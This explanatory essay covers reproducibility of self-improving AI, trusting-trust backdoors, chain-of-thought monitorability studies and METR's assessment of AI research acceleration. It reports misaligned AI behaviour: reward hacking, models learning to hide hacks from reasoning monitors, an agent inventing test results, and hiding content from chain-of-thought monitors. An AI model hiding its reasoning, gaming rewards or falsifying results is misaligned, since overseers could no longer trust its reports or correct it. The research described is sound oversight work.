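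This is more difficult with AI models, partly because of how computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and the total of 100.8 would round to 101. Large training runs split the additions among many processors, and the order can vary from one run to the next. The small differences this causes build up over many steps.

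In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) regards this as an engineering problem that people can solve with some loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from 1,000 repeated runs of a model with about 8 billion weights, but the system processed roughly 60% less text in the same time. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. These figures are for running a model, and training one again is much more expensive. Hatta accepts that fully reproducing the largest models is currently unrealistic for most organisations, and suggests that outsiders could rebuild samples of the training process instead.

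Hatta proposes a signed, append-only log of every change a self-improving system makes to itself. It would contain every saved copy of the model, every edit the system made to its training code, and every dataset it generated or selected for its own use. This is much more than an ordinary version history contains. For instance, if the model writes its own practice problems, the log must include the problems themselves, because running the same instructions again may produce different ones.

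Hatta also says that if a system rewrites its training code, the new code must still give reproducible results and people must be able to audit the rewrite. He admits that this is an unsolved research problem and that it is not obvious whether any proposed design meets the requirement. An agent might improve training by drawing on live web pages that will be different tomorrow, or by letting thousands of processors exchange results in whatever order they finish. Either change could produce a better model that nobody can rebuild. A rule against all such changes would preserve reproducibility but also rule out some real improvements, so a company racing its competitors would have a reason to relax it and lose reproducibility by choice rather than by error.

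### Clean source code, compromised program

Unless the rebuilding tools are sound, an identical rebuild doesn't show that the record is complete. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and an existing compiler usually translates the source code of a new one.

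Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. The first adds a secret way in when the compiler translates the program that checks passwords. The second adds both alterations to the new compiler when the old one translates a clean copy of the compiler's source code. The person responsible can then delete the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler will still contain them. Anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect people from a program they have not created entirely themselves.

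Rebuilding the program with the same compiler would not help either, because the compiler would insert the secret entrance again. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. This second compiler translates the suspect compiler's clean source code, and the resulting program then translates the same source again. If no one has tampered with the suspect compiler, the program this produces should be identical to it. The test works as long as the second compiler does not contain the same tampering.

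An AI model that writes training problems for its successor resembles the compiler, because it could pass on a tendency that appears nowhere in the training code. In Thompson's example somebody has to tamper deliberately, but a model could pass on a tendency without anyone intending it, because the examples it writes reflect its habits.

Wheeler's test has no exact equivalent here. People can compare the results of two uncompromised compilers bit by bit. But if a company replaced the model that wrote the training problems with an unrelated one, it would get a different successor even if nothing was wrong with either model. Staff could compare the two successors' behavior and might find a large difference in, say, honesty, but they would have to know what to look for.

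### What a faithful record leaves out

An unaltered log may still be incomplete. A hash chain can reveal that somebody changed an entry, but not that a change to the agent was never logged. Companies can look for gaps by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the bill for processor time. If the entries account for 9,400 of the 10,000 processor-hours on the bill, somebody should ask about the other 600. This might expose an unrecorded training run, but not an edit to the agent's instructions, which takes almost no processor time and can change its behaviour just as much.

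A complete log may be too long to read. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), Google researchers recorded every program, message and event as a team of agents played a computer game for more than a day. Another agent watched for cheating and the researchers read a sample of the logs, and neither check found any. This suggests that cheating was not frequent, but a sample can easily miss rare events. If 100 entries in a log of 10,000 show cheating, a person who reads 200 at random has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If only five do, the chance is about 10%. A single important change to a training recipe would also be easy to miss, because it may appear in only a few entries.

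The system may also have written the log itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent invented test results that looked like a record of tests, and they misled the agent itself. A separate program that logs each command as it runs would have no entry for a test that never took place. But it can record only what the agent did. To learn the agent's reasons, people would still depend on what it wrote, including the chain of thought it writes before acting.

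Changes to a model's weights are the hardest to interpret. The instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment was a sentence in a file, so a person could find it, understand it and delete it. If training had put the same habit into the weights, a perfect log would contain the planted tasks, the training settings and copies of the model before and after. Comparing the copies would show slight differences in a very large number of weights, but no single difference would correspond to the habit. Staff who already suspected the planted tasks could retrain the model without them and see whether the habit disappeared. Without that suspicion, they would have to work out which of the many things in the log to leave out when retraining.

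## Experiments on whether models' reasoning stays readable

If an AI agent replaces one training dataset with another overnight, the log will show the swap, but the agent's chain of thought may be the only record of why it happened. A person reading it can check a stated reason, such as that the old dataset was full of duplicates, and can spot a worrying remark, such as that the new dataset looks a lot like the test questions. If people ask the agent for its reasons the next day, it will write a new explanation, which may have little to do with what led to the swap.

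The chain of thought deserves some trust because the model needs it for problems that take many steps. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as most people do when they multiply four-digit numbers. Because this text is part of the calculation, it will probably reveal something about how the model reached its answer. It reveals less if the model can do more steps without writing, or if training shapes the text for some other purpose, and researchers have now measured both.

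These experiments measure a property called monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release.

### Reading the reasoning of models that cheat

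Much of this research began with reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. In March 2025, *CoT Monitoring* described an OpenAI training run in which GPT-4o checked a stronger, new reasoning model's coding work for reward hacking. GPT-4o caught much more of it when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it could see only the actions and outputs. The reasoning model often stated in plain language how it planned to subvert the task. OpenAI's researchers also tried penalising the model for these statements, and found that with enough of this training, a model stopped stating its intention but continued to cheat.

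In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations published a joint warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They described reading models' reasoning as a promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile, way to oversee AI systems. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor that reasoning.

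Later that year, *Monitoring Monitorability* proposed three kinds of test. An intervention test changes something about a task, for instance by adding a hint, and checks whether the reasoning reveals that the change affected the answer. The second kind checks whether the reasoning reveals which method the model used, and the third checks whether it reveals a particular property of the result. If a misleading hint changes a model's answers to 40 questions, and a monitor can tell this from the reasoning in 30 cases, the monitor has found 75% of the hint's effects. A fair score must also count false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every answer would find all 40. On tests like these, the leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought usually revealed more.

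### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more common. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 90%. To discourage shortcuts, the developer sets the software to deduct 0.8 points whenever the chain of thought mentions one.

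| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, the model scores the same whether or not it mentions the shortcut, so training does not favour leaving it out. Once the penalty is added, the silent shortcut scores nine times as much as the open one and three times as much as honest work. The model does not need to want to deceive anyone for this to happen, and neither did Ofria's digital organisms. If the software could recognise the shortcut in the code itself, both kinds of shortcut would score 0.1 and honest work would score highest.

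*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one of its training runs. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

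If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126. Use of the telltale words fell by more than half, but the number of hacks that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, so it must have been using far fewer of those words even in cases that still counted as open. Anyone who tracked cheating by those words would have thought that it had fallen sharply, when it had risen by about a quarter.

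In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the model stopped mentioning hacking because of the penalty, and not because it was getting better at the tasks and writing less about them. But these runs were small, and a larger model or a stronger penalty could give quite different figures.

The misplaced penalty was a simple slip, but it is hard to notice because its first visible effect looks like success. Staff who read the reasoning for signs of cheating would find fewer of them each week. Google could detect the change because it also had a measure based on the solutions. A developer could also check for the fault before training starts by giving the scoring software two copies of the same attempt with different reasoning attached. If the scores differ, the reasoning is affecting them.

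### Harder problems with nothing written down

Reasoning can also become less informative without any misconfiguration. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how two proxies for monitorability depend on pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. The first proxy is how capable a model is when it cannot write out its reasoning. The second, called controllability, is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains.

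Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its perplexity. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means that, on average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. Wang and colleagues find that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability.

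Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a company would lose some readability just by pretraining its models well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the relationship and asks every leading company to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has. The evidence is a strong correlation, which doesn't establish the cause. Larger models, for example, tend to have lower perplexity, but they can also do more computation before each token. But a developer who wants a better model will usually get both, whichever one reduces readability.

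The same post mentions a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out as text.

Astra also did unusually well in tests by AISI, whose researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best previously tested model. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not the time the models took. Much of this nearly sevenfold jump comes from a single model, so it might reflect something particular to Astra rather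 than a pace that later models will keep up.

AISI had expected some decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

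A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, just as people who are good at mental arithmetic often use paper. OpenAI's own tests of Astra come closer to measuring how much its written reasoning reveals. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model, which reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI knew this when it released the model, so it accepted the risk of losing readability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote both the 2025 warning and the study by Wang and colleagues.

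### Control over the written reasoning

The evidence on whether models can control their reasoning looked reassuring at first. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still did not comply. Models that struggle to follow such instructions probably cannot keep evidence out of their reasoning either.

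Following the instruction is a proxy for whether a model with bad goals of its own would shape its reasoning to protect them, which is harder to test. Models scored slightly higher when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models did somewhat better than small ones, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both made it harder for models to control their reasoning. One openly available model's score fell to less than a tenth of its starting value as it trained on mathematics.

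By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. This result and the earlier one may both be right. Training on mathematics rewards correct answers but not following instructions about style, whereas a company's full training program probably includes many tasks that reward following instructions closely. A model trained on those tasks might also follow instructions about its reasoning. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the earlier result is weak evidence about how a commercial model turns out.

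Wang and colleagues found that training on text written by other models can also increase controllability. This matters more for self-improvement, because AI systems are likely to write more of the training material as they do more of the work of building their successors. Readability could then decline a little with each generation, even if the training always followed the plan.

AISI's tests similarly found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, 凤凰网 reports, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models that received explicit instructions and has no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

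A model can also have this ability for months before anyone measures it. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on OpenAI's controllability tasks than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the tasks did not yet exist. OpenAI has since promised to report controllability in the system cards of its new frontier models.

### From test problems to research work

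A competition problem has one right answer, and a student can solve it in a single sitting. Research inside a company involves a long series of smaller judgements, such as which of six experiments to run next or whether an odd result is worth a second look. Many of these take an experienced researcher well under 40 minutes. If Astra's ability carried over to them, an agent could make such a choice without written reasoning, and the record would show only the choice. None of these experiments tested whether the ability carries over, and skill at mathematics without written reasoning might not predict skill at these judgements well.

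Long projects leave a lot of text because an agent that works for several days has to keep notes, and agents that work together have to tell each other what they found. But notes written for another agent tend to contain results and instructions without the reasons for them. An investigator might find that one agent changed the data mixture because another recommended it, and that the second agent's reasoning contains only the words "mixture B looks better".

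That example involves no misbehaviour, so a monitorability test would probably have nothing to detect. Most of the tests measure whether reasoning reveals cheating or some other specific fact about the model's actions. Someone deciding whether to keep a change needs to know why the agent predicted it would help, and whether that prediction was sound. An honest agent could score well on the tests without providing this information.

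People couldn't read all the reasoning of a thousand agents, just as they couldn't check all their changes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another's actions and reasoning. A test with an AI monitor measures whether that monitor can read the reasoning, not how much the people in charge would understand if they read the same text.

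### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can at least avoid damaging the reasoning directly. OpenAI has committed to not applying training pressure to its frontier models' chains of thought, and Dragan and Popa cite the faulty run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy removes the incentive in the table above. It cannot by itself prevent an accident like Google's, since nobody intended that penalty, and it does not address the effect of better pretraining. To avoid that effect, a company would have to turn down some improvements, such as an architecture that does more of its calculation between tokens, while its competitors adopted them.

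Models still have to write things down to solve hard tasks, which is probably the best reason for optimism. If a model can do at most the work that would take a student 6 minutes before it has to write something down, a two-hour problem takes 20 stretches of work, with at least 19 notes between them. If the limit rises to 40 minutes, the same problem takes three stretches and at least two notes. This picture is crude, because problems do not divide so neatly and models often write more than they need to. But it suggests that reasoning will stay informative longest on the hardest work, and that more work will be hidden between notes as models improve. *Astra is hard to monitor* is much more pessimistic, predicting that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job that OpenAI now relies on it for.

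Researchers have also tried to restore readability through training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets the observer predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits.

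They tested the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. The method made the reasoning of all three easier to monitor. In unaltered models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one.

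The method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, which is not quite the same as reasoning that explains it. An agent that wrote "I will now switch to mixture B" before every switch would make its actions easy to predict without giving a reason for any of them. The method also puts training pressure directly on the chain of thought, though it is much more benign than Google's penalty. A company that had promised to leave the reasoning alone would have to decide whether trying to make it more readable breaks the promise.

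## What companies and outside assessors measure about the pace

An agent's written reasoning can show why it made one decision, but not whether development as a whole is speeding up. To find that out, companies count things such as lines of code, ask their staff, and give successive models the same tests. Each figure in the table describes a speedup at Anthropic.

| What people measured | Result | Compared with |
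|---|---|---|
| Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Research staff's output, by their own estimate (March 2026) | 4 times | the same projects without AI |
| Code merged per engineer per day (second quarter of 2026) | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff's speed at their own work, by their own estimate (October 2026) | 12 times | working without the model |
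| A small training program after Claude had optimised it (April 2026) | 52 times | the original program |

All five could be accurate, because they measure different things. Someone who wants to know how soon the next model will outgrow the current safeguards needs something like the benchmark index, which is also the hardest of the five to get right.

### Code, polls and timed tests

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If anything, 80% is slightly too low, because the remainder includes lines generated by other software and some that Anthropic failed to trace to Claude. But this share doesn't measure how fast the company works. If Claude wrote all the code and engineers spent the time they saved checking it, the company would be no faster.

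The amount of code is a better guide, though not a good one. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the amount of code doubles but the work done doesn't. People also ask for more code when it takes them almost no effort to get it. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so the fixes were useful but didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

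Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new lines of code are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models all imply that the eightfold figure still means coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. That is a large assumption about the quality of the lines, and others at METR disagree with him.

A different problem with staff surveys is that people may not answer the question the company asked. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold gain would mean on one natural reading. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much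 as having its staff work without AI but four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. Someone who codes four times as fast with AI, but spends half the day on things AI doesn't speed up, could easily answer "four" even though they get through the whole day's work only 1.6 times as fast.

Timed tests don't rely on opinions. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task stays the same, so the comparison between models is fair. However, the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it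 as a speed-up of real training.

These figures don't show who makes the decisions. Anthropic says AI led 1% of its research work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Since people at the company still set the goals, leading presumably means deciding how the work proceeds rather than carrying out steps a person has chosen. A straight line through the two figures would reach 100% in late 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast.

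A rising share of AI-led work measures how much people have handed over, not whether the work is going better. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. So a company that let Claude lead everything would avoid some bad decisions and lose some good ones, and its share of AI-led work would be 100% whichever effect was larger.

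OpenAI's published figures also mostly measure how much work agents do. The share of its research computing power used to run coding models rose a hundredfold. This is a big change in how its researchers work, but the resulting models could have improved a lot or fairly little.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the gain in the models themselves. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equivalent to two and a half full-time people. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing, and employee surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*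 (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

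The part of the evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on one index. A single test can't compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, because a test that the old model found hard is usually one that the new model gets almost entirely right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests of different difficulty, and Anthropic has its own version. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a method that places models and tests on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a problem is

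1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty of a set of problems solves 73% of them. At two units it solves 88%, at three 95% and at four 98%. If models A and B have taken an easy test, and B and C a hard one, the method can compare A with C even though they have no test in common.

In METR's main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

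That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The calculation also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of problems varies. When METR tried other assumptions, the answer ranged from 1.1, which would be a negligible acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

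Such assumptions matter so much for strong models because the formula treats going from 95% to 98% on a test as the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 73%. Near the top of a test, a few badly written questions can therefore change a model's estimated ability a lot. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models get nearly everything right. The measure becomes less precise as the models improve, which is when people most need it.

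When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how quickly its models were improving. For example, if the index seemed to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 but ability was actually rising by 13.5, a later rise of 19 points a year would be an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's models alone are the better guide. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

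Unreleased models strengthen the case that the pace of progress has changed lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

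### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A faster pace need not come from self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Claude was then writing almost none of Anthropic's code, so the industry's speedup probably came from a new way of training models rather than from AI doing the research.

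METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and the causes are additive, it would have risen to only 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The interviews supported more than one explanation for the speed-up. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff, who had the best access to the evidence, did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's reasons for the 80% are largely redacted, so readers can see why it ruled out some alternatives but cannot check how it arrived at the number.

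Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. Suppose each had been contributing half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the pace, because all of the extra progress must come from efficiency.

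Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power stays fixed, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten for today because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

This is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls in October. A researcher who feels 12 times faster and an assessor who finds that the models are improving twice as fast could therefore both be right. But the match is weak confirmation, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were one third instead of half, tripling the output would take 27 times as much labour.

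An index that climbs at one steady rate until October 2025 and at double that rate afterwards does not show whether the pace will keep rising. A feedback loop might produce that pattern in its first year, but so would a single large improvement in working methods. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

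### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that the cause could plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

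Anthropic had been reporting on automated research before it adopted this version. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate. The survey Anthropic cited was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary of it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's more important criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR later estimated that this was already happening in 2026.

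The next assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the speedup implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

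In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

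In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in the filing for its planned public share offering, and companies can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of such filings. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the pace is measured. The threshold compares the current pace with an earlier one, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company is moving only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 divided by 1.2). Someone could then sincerely say that the pace has doubled but that AI has not doubled it. The baseline also matters.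 METR used an average over nineteen months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, and a faster baseline would make the measured acceleration smaller.

Even with a precise definition, nobody could say with much accuracy when the pace crossed the threshold. If the pace rose steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 times the old rate over a year, an estimate that was off by 0.5 would date the crossing six months too early or too late. An error of 0.5 is well within the range that METR considered unsurprising.

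Neither problem explains why the public and private wording differed. Anthropic had already written privately that the figure might be above two, but told the public only that it was not. Counting a missing survey answer as a "no" was plainly an error. Leaving the uncertainty out of the public version might have been an editor's oversight, or a deliberate choice by somebody who thought the simpler sentence was good enough. The effect on readers is the same, but the difference matters more for judging the company, because a better editing process would prevent an oversight but not a deliberate choice.

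Anthropic itself had not lost track of the pace. By midsummer, its staff knew that research had sped up a lot, by a factor of roughly two. They knew less about the cause, and they could not say with confidence whether they had crossed their own threshold. That may be good enough for an early warning if the company acts when a crossing becomes plausible. If the company waits until it is sure, it could easily lose the months that the warning was supposed to provide, because the measure is imprecise.

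### What outsiders can find out

People outside Anthropic knew much less. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. An outsider who dates progress by product launches would miss such a model, even though it may already be helping to build its successor. METR avoided this problem by dating each model from when it became available to most Anthropic employees.

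METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers do not have the means to check the published conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

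Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since an account of exactly which methods had doubled the pace would be valuable to any competitor, but it only justifies keeping the details from competitors. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A government office that could read the full evidence without publishing it would meet the same need for outside review more routinely.

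Outsiders also learned all this late. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's review of it appeared on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after that cutoff. At twice the old pace, sixteen weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. Even well-informed observers had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

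Anthropic had invited METR, which notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. Chan and colleagues find gaps in the rules on reporting how companies use AI internally. For example, a reporting duty that begins when a company releases a model would never apply to a model it keeps for its own researchers.

Better measures would help both companies and outsiders. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a separate paper by Chan and different co-authors, proposes several that do not depend on benchmarks. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. If a company's budget goes from $3 billion for computing and $1 billion for staff to $12 billion and $1 billion, the share rises from 75% to 92%. That rise could mean that machines are taking over the work, or only that the company has started to run bigger experiments.

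Another measure is how researchers divide their time. If they used to spend two days a week writing code and now spend those days reading agents' results, people are still involved in the work, and an auditor can see where. If reading time also shrinks while the number of experiments grows, oversight is probably weakening. Chan and co-authors also suggest counting incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the people or controls overseeing them. A falling count could mean that the systems are behaving better or that they are getting better at avoiding detection, so it would be useful only alongside a test of how many such attempts the company catches.

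Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use, as Anthropic has since done with its unreleased model. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines", meaning limits on capabilities or kinds of development that companies must not cross.

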